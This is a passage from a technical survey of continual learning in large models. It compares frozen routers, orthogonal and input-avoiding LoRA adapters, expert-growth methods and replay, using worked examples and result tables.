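| 10 | Trained throughout | 9.1 | 10.3 |

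The results strongly support freezing the router, since training it throughout gave lower accuracy than using a single expert. The evidence on the number of experts is much weaker. Going from eight to ten experts improved results on CIFAR-100 but worsened them on Tiny ImageNet, and two settings are too few to test a rule about $N\ln N$.

The theory also assumes that every dataset contains a clear signal of its task and that all tasks come from a fixed pool. In an open-ended sequence, a new kind of task could arrive after the router has stopped learning. The router would then send it to an expert trained for a different task, and training that expert on the new task could overwrite what it had learned.

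## Frozen adapters and experts in large pretrained models

Developers can freeze a large pretrained model from the start and add a small trainable part for each task. The original network has no capacity left before the first task, so all learning happens in the added parts. Ruder and colleagues described this in 2023 as the most common arrangement for leading models, which usually become modular only after pretraining. Freezing protects the original weights, but the added parts can still interfere with one another.

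### Low-rank adapters

The usual added part is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the layer computes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

The matrix $A$ has $r$ rows and reduces the input $x$ to $r$ numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and turns those numbers into a change in the output. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

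With $d = 4096$, $W$ has 16,777,216 parameters. At $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 parameters each, so one adapter has 65,536, or 0.39% of the number in $W$. Together, 256 adapters have as many parameters as $W$.

Separate adapters are a strict form of parameter isolation if something selects the right adapter for each input. Developers can instead add every finished adapter to the weights, so that $W$ becomes $W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots$. The model then stays the same size and needs no task label. But every adapter acts on every input, so a new one can change the answers on old tasks even though the old adapters are frozen.

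### Separate directions for each task

O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced, tries to limit this interference by making adapters perpendicular. For an old task $i$ and a new task $t$, it aims for

$$B_i^{\top}B_t = 0$$

The two adapters then change the output in perpendicular directions. Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $B_i^{\top}B_t$ over all old tasks $i$, which encourages this but does not enforce it exactly.

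Published descriptions differ on which matrix the condition applies to. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) also places it on the output side. In *CoDe-LoRA*, Liu, Fang and He (2026) place it on the input side, as $A_iA_t^{\top} = 0$, so that the adapters respond to perpendicular input directions.

In both versions, at most $d/r$ tasks can be strictly separate in a layer, because a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions and each task takes $r$ of them. With $d = 4096$, that is 512 tasks at rank 8 and 64 tasks at rank 64. O-LoRA could learn more tasks than this because it uses a penalty, but the adapters would have to overlap.

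Adapters can interfere even when they are perpendicular to each other, because interference also depends on the inputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs, the old adapter projects them onto the direction (1, 0), and the new one projects them onto (0, 1). An old-task input of (2, 1) has a projection of 1 onto the new adapter's direction, so the new adapter changes the output.

### Avoiding the inputs of old tasks

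*InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) instead compares each new adapter with old inputs. If $A_tx = 0$ for every input $x$ from an old task, then $B_tA_tx$ is also zero, so the new adapter has no effect on that task. In the example, the new adapter could read the direction (1, −2), because the input (2, 1) then gives 2 − 2 = 0.

InfLoRA fixes $A_t$ before training and trains only $B_t$:

1. Pass the new task's data through the model and record the inputs to each layer.
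2. Remove the parts of those inputs that lie in the main directions of old-task inputs. The method stores these directions, but no old examples.
3. Set the rows of $A_t$ to the $r$ strongest directions in what remains.
4. Train $B_t$, merge the adapter into the weights, and add the new task's main input directions to the stored ones.

The capacity left for new tasks now depends on how many dimensions the old inputs span, as well as on $r$. If the two-input layer had also received (1, 1) from an old task, no safe direction would remain. Liang and Li acknowledge that the space for new tasks shrinks. They slow the shrinkage by storing the old inputs less exactly, which leaves more room but allows some interference.

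They tested the method in class-incremental learning on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives final accuracy.

| Directions that the new adapter reads | 5 tasks (%) | 10 tasks (%) | 20 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.49 | 67.38 | 56.17 |
| Strongest in the new task | 67.01 | 57.91 | 40.73 |
| Random, but avoiding old inputs | 75.94 | 74.61 | 68.79 |
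| Strongest in the new task after removing old inputs (InfLoRA) | 77.52 | 75.65 | 71.01 |

Most of InfLoRA's gain comes from choosing directions that avoid old tasks' inputs, especially with 20 tasks. Choosing directions only for the new task was worse than choosing them at random, presumably because different tasks rely on many of the same strong directions. Joint training reached 81.14%. InfLoRA's accuracy falls as the number of tasks rises, but not necessarily because it runs out of directions, since more tasks also mean more classes that the model was never trained to tell apart.

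### Fifteen language tasks

Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on sequences of text-classification tasks using T5-large, an older language model. Liu and colleagues later added newer methods to the comparison. The table gives average accuracy after the last task, over three task orders.

| Method | Short sequences (%) | 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on every task | 43.7 | 1.6 |
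| New adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| N-LoRA, a successor | 78.8 | 72.4 |
| CLoRA, a successor | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| Separate adapters, chosen by a router | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Separate adapters, correct one given | 81.4 | 77.5 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Most of O-LoRA's advantage over a single adapter comes from giving each task new parameters, which raised accuracy on 15 tasks by almost 60 points. Penalizing overlap between the tasks' adapters added another 8.4 points. O-LoRA's accuracy also depended on task order, and was 72.3%, 64.8% and 71.6% in three different orders.

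At rank 10, the rank Liu and colleagues used to study O-LoRA, each task takes 10 directions. T5-large's layers are 1,024 units wide, so they have room for 102 separate tasks. Fifteen tasks use about 15% of the directions, but O-LoRA was already 7.9 points less accurate than separate adapters by then, so a shortage of directions cannot explain the gap.

### When separation costs transfer

When tasks are kept separate, a new task cannot build on useful directions that an old task already occupies. In *CoDe-LoRA*, Liu and colleagues measured how much of each new update lay in the directions of earlier ones. The share was 5.05% to 5.63% without the penalty and 0.47% to 0.64% with it. Average transfer to the next task fell from 49.45 to 43.70 when the penalty was added. They ran this comparison with one task order and one random seed.

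O-LoRA's penalty may be unnecessary when tasks are unrelated. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds that O-LoRA helps little when the tasks' updates are already nearly perpendicular. In that case, forgetting also depends little on the adapter's rank.

Separation is most useful for tasks that resemble each other but must stay distinct. In *SeqLoRA*, Parsa, Simsar and colleagues (2026) taught an image generator individual people, objects and styles, one at a time, and kept the adapters exactly perpendicular. They then generated pictures with several of these concepts and measured leakage, or how much each concept resembled the others. Their method reduced leakage from 0.434 to 0.386 among visually similar concepts, while leakage among diverse concepts was low with or without it.

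### How far the budget has been tested

Parsa and colleagues state how many concepts their method can learn. Their layers have 768 inputs and their adapters have rank 4, which allows 192 concepts. They trained up to 101, a little over half the limit, and the generated images still resembled the originals more closely than images from the methods they compared it with.

The experiments measured forgetting only up to 32 concepts, a sixth of the budget. The average loss in similarity to the original images was 0.022 after 8 concepts and 0.013 after 32, so it did not grow. When 16 concepts were learned in random orders, later ones were not systematically worse. No experiment here came close to using all the directions, so it is unclear how sharply learning declines near the limit.

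A lower rank leaves more capacity for later tasks and can also reduce interference. Raising the rank from 4 to 8 increased leakage from 0.200 to 0.221. *OrthoSkillVLA* (2026), a study of robot skills, found that raising it from 64 to 96 hardly improved the learning of new skills but cut final success from 83.50% to 74.06%. Its explanation is that the extra directions carry little useful signal and disturb earlier skills.

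Choi (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, tracked O-LoRA over 24 monthly updates of facts. The overlap between each new update and earlier ones rose almost linearly, from 0.0020 in month 2 to 0.0476 in month 23. Choi considers this consistent with growing pressure on the available directions. But the measure appears to add up the overlap with every earlier month, and the number of earlier months grew from 1 to 22. Divided by that number, the overlap barely changed, from 0.0020 to about 0.0022. The jump to 0.2017 in month 24 is harder to interpret, because that month had fewer facts than usual.

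### Reclaiming weak directions

Liu (2026) finds in *MLoRA* that updates during sequential training concentrate in a few directions and leave much of an adapter's nominal rank unused. Under a strict $d/r$ budget, those unused directions would still count as taken.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Structured Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning*, reclaim them. Their method, E²-LoRA, treats the $d$ output directions of a layer as a pool that all tasks share:

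1. After training on a task, measure how its adapter changes the layer's outputs on a sample of the task's data.
2. Rotate the adapter so that its first direction carries as much of this change as possible, the second as much of the rest as possible, and so on.
3. When a new task arrives, keep only enough directions of each old adapter to preserve a set share of its effect.
4. Give the released directions to the new task. If task $t$ would get fewer than $d/t$ directions, remove more of the weakest ones from old tasks.

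For example, if the four directions of an adapter carry 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of its effect, a threshold of 98% keeps the first two and releases the others. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given number of directions kept, this choice changes the layer's average output on the old task as little as possible.

With 4,096 directions, the tenth task gets at least 410 and the 512th gets 8. This allocation is more flexible than a fixed rank, but it no longer guarantees that old adapters stay unchanged. Golkar and colleagues' graceful forgetting prunes each task only once, whereas E²-LoRA can trim the same old adapter again whenever a new task needs room. Li and colleagues expect the loss to be negligible because E²-LoRA removes the weakest directions first. A negligible loss becomes less likely as the number of tasks grows and only important directions remain.

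### Choosing among separate adapters

CoDe-LoRA stores a separate frozen adapter for each task, so tasks don't have to share a budget of directions. It also stores a prototype for each task, which is the average of the frozen base model's representations of ten training examples. At test time, it compares the input with all the prototypes and uses the adapter whose prototype is closest. The prototypes don't become outdated, because the base model never changes.

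If the best match has a cosine similarity of 0.75 or less, the model uses a shared adapter that combines knowledge from all tasks. On the 15 language tasks, the shared adapter alone scored 65.0%, the routed adapters alone 76.5%, and the complete method 79.1%. The routed adapters scored only one point lower than separate adapters did when the correct one was supplied, so routing errors did little harm.

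The complete method even outperformed a baseline that used separate adapters and was given the correct one. This gain may not come from better sharing of knowledge, because the method also recalibrates the scores of the possible labels. The tasks may also be unusually easy to route, since they come from different datasets with their own instructions. Mistaking one dataset of film or product reviews for another may not change the answer.

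### Adding experts to a language model

Adapters slightly change existing layers, while a mixture of experts can gain whole new blocks of neurons. In a language model, its router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). In the previous section's theory, experts were independent, but in a language model they share other layers, which can also change.

In *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced Lifelong-MoE. They trained a model on English web pages, then on text in other languages, then on conversations. The number of experts per expert layer grew from 16 to 28 to 32, but each token still used only two. Before each new stage, they froze the old experts and the old part of the router. The attention layers and other shared layers stayed trainable.

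Freezing the old part of the router keeps the old experts' scores fixed for a given input to the layer, but a new expert can still score higher and be chosen instead. Lifelong-MoE limits this only indirectly, with an extra loss term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of its previous version.

The table shows scores on English question answering, which depends mainly on the first stage, and on translation, which depends mainly on the second. The two comparison methods used a model without experts.

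| Method | Questions, after stage 1 | Questions, after stage 3 | Translation, after stage 2 | Translation, after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong-MoE | 33.66 | 20.22 (−39.9%) | 22.63 | 19.16 (−15.3%) |
| Replay, 25% old data | 25.23 | 14.18 (−43.7%) | 12.34 | 7.54 (−38.8%) |
| Penalty on weight changes | 25.23 | 12.99 (−48.5%) | 20.77 | 5.66 (−72.7%) |

Lifelong-MoE lost much less translation performance than replay did, but only slightly less question-answering performance. It had an advantage in this comparison because it had many more total parameters and already performed better after the first stage.

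Freezing itself seems to have contributed little. In a smaller model that grew from 4 to 16 experts, the question-answering score was 6.90 with nothing frozen, 6.39 with only the old experts frozen, and 6.98 with both the old experts and the old router weights frozen. The shared layers kept changing, so the frozen experts received different inputs from those they were trained on.

### Experts trained beside a fixed public model

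*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model and freezes its shared layers, including attention, as well as its expert. Each owner of a private dataset then trains one new expert beside the public one. Because the public parts stay frozen, all the new experts learn to work with the same layers. The owners can train at different times, without sharing their data.

The router has one vector for each expert. Shi and colleagues initialize a new expert's vector to the average representation of its owner's documents, then train it together with the expert. To combine the experts, they stack the vectors.

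During training, each new expert competes only with the public one, never with the other new experts. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias $b_i$ to its score, and prefer it to the public expert only if

$$r_i\cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x$$

Suppose the public expert scores 2.0 for a token and a new expert scores 2.3. With a bias of −0.5, the new expert's score falls to 1.8, so the token stays with the public expert. The bias makes a new expert less likely to receive inputs it isn't suited to, but it can't rule this out. Removing an expert and its list restores the model exactly as it was without them.

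Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active for each token. Across 31 tasks, adding experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model and beat earlier model-merging methods by 10.1%. Ordinary continued training on the private datasets improved some tasks but caused catastrophic forgetting. These results show that independently trained experts can work together, but they don't measure how performance on old data changes as experts are added one by one.

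### Learning slowed while room remained

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, let every weight move, but only within a fixed range. Many published models store each weight in 4 bits, so a whole range of values rounds to the same stored number. As long as an update stays within that range, rounding the new weights gives back the published file exactly. A trained weight is

$$w = \hat{w} + M\tanh(s\,u)$$

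where $\hat{w}$ is its current value, $M$ the distance to the nearer edge of the range, $s$ a fixed number, and $u$ the matching entry of a low-rank product $BA$. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its range.

After each task, each weight's new value becomes its starting point for the next. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and a weight moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the room $M$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. Learning might slow because this room runs out.

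In the main test, the experimenters taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model six sets of 500 facts. They rounded the weights again after the second and fourth sets, which produced a new file each time and restored some room. With replay of old facts, the model learned only 53% as much on the sixth set as on the first, and without replay only 45%. Yet the average room never fell below 62% of what it was after the first set.

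A control experiment kept every range at its full size. Recall of newly taught facts still fell by half, from 54.6% on the first set to 27.1% on the last. This decline was only about a quarter smaller than in an ordinary sequence, so most of the decline must have a cause other than range size.

Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown in learning to the $\tanh$ function, which is almost flat near −1 and 1, so weights pushed that far receive very little gradient. HAT's sharp gates have the same problem. In one run, the share of weights past 99% of their allowed range rose from 0.28% to 2.38% over six sets. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because these weights are still a small minority and, across six sequences, the average distance that weights had moved did not predict how much learning slowed.

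Staying within the range did not protect old facts either. At the end, the model retained 84.9% of what it had learned from the first set when trained with replay, but only 16.7% without it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, replay kept every earlier set at 92.8% or more of its original level in both runs. New learning still fell by about half, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, dropped by 13.7 points.

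### Comparisons with replay and plain fine-tuning in 2026

Choi's test is the clearest recent comparison of O-LoRA with replay, though it covers only small models. It used 4,739 facts that changed in Wikidata, a public database, over 24 months. The score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about all months so far, averaged over the 24 months. These results are for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters.

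| Method | Accuracy on updated facts |
|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 0.644 |
| One adapter, trained month after month | 0.657 |
| Replay of all earlier facts, rank 8 | 0.846 |
| Replay of all earlier facts, rank 72 | 0.979 |
| Looking facts up in an external store, no training | 0.999 |

O-LoRA did no better than plain sequential training, and replay did far better than both. With replay, however, a higher rank lowered accuracy on unchanged facts from 0.739 to 0.682. Replay also means training on the full history every month, which takes more compute as the history grows.

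On the 15 language tasks, by contrast, replay scored 54.2% and O-LoRA 69.6%. The type of task may explain part of the difference. Every month of facts has the same question format, so the updates are similar, while the language tasks require different kinds of answers. The replay methods also differed, since Choi replayed all the old examples and Wang and colleagues replayed from a limited store of them. *CoDe-LoRA* repeats Wang and colleagues' 2023 replay scores unchanged.

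Choi also shows that comparing against a weak version of replay can reverse a ranking. At rank 8, a method that replays old facts only every six months beat monthly replay by 4 points, but at rank 72 it lost by more than 9 points. The *CoDe-LoRA* comparison is therefore good evidence that routed adapters beat merged ones, but weak evidence that they beat well-tuned replay.

Model size may also matter. The six-month method's lead over rank-8 replay shrank from 4.0 points in the one-billion-parameter model to 0.6 in a three-billion-parameter model. No study cited here compares frozen adapters or experts with full replay on a long task sequence in a model anywhere near the size of today's largest.
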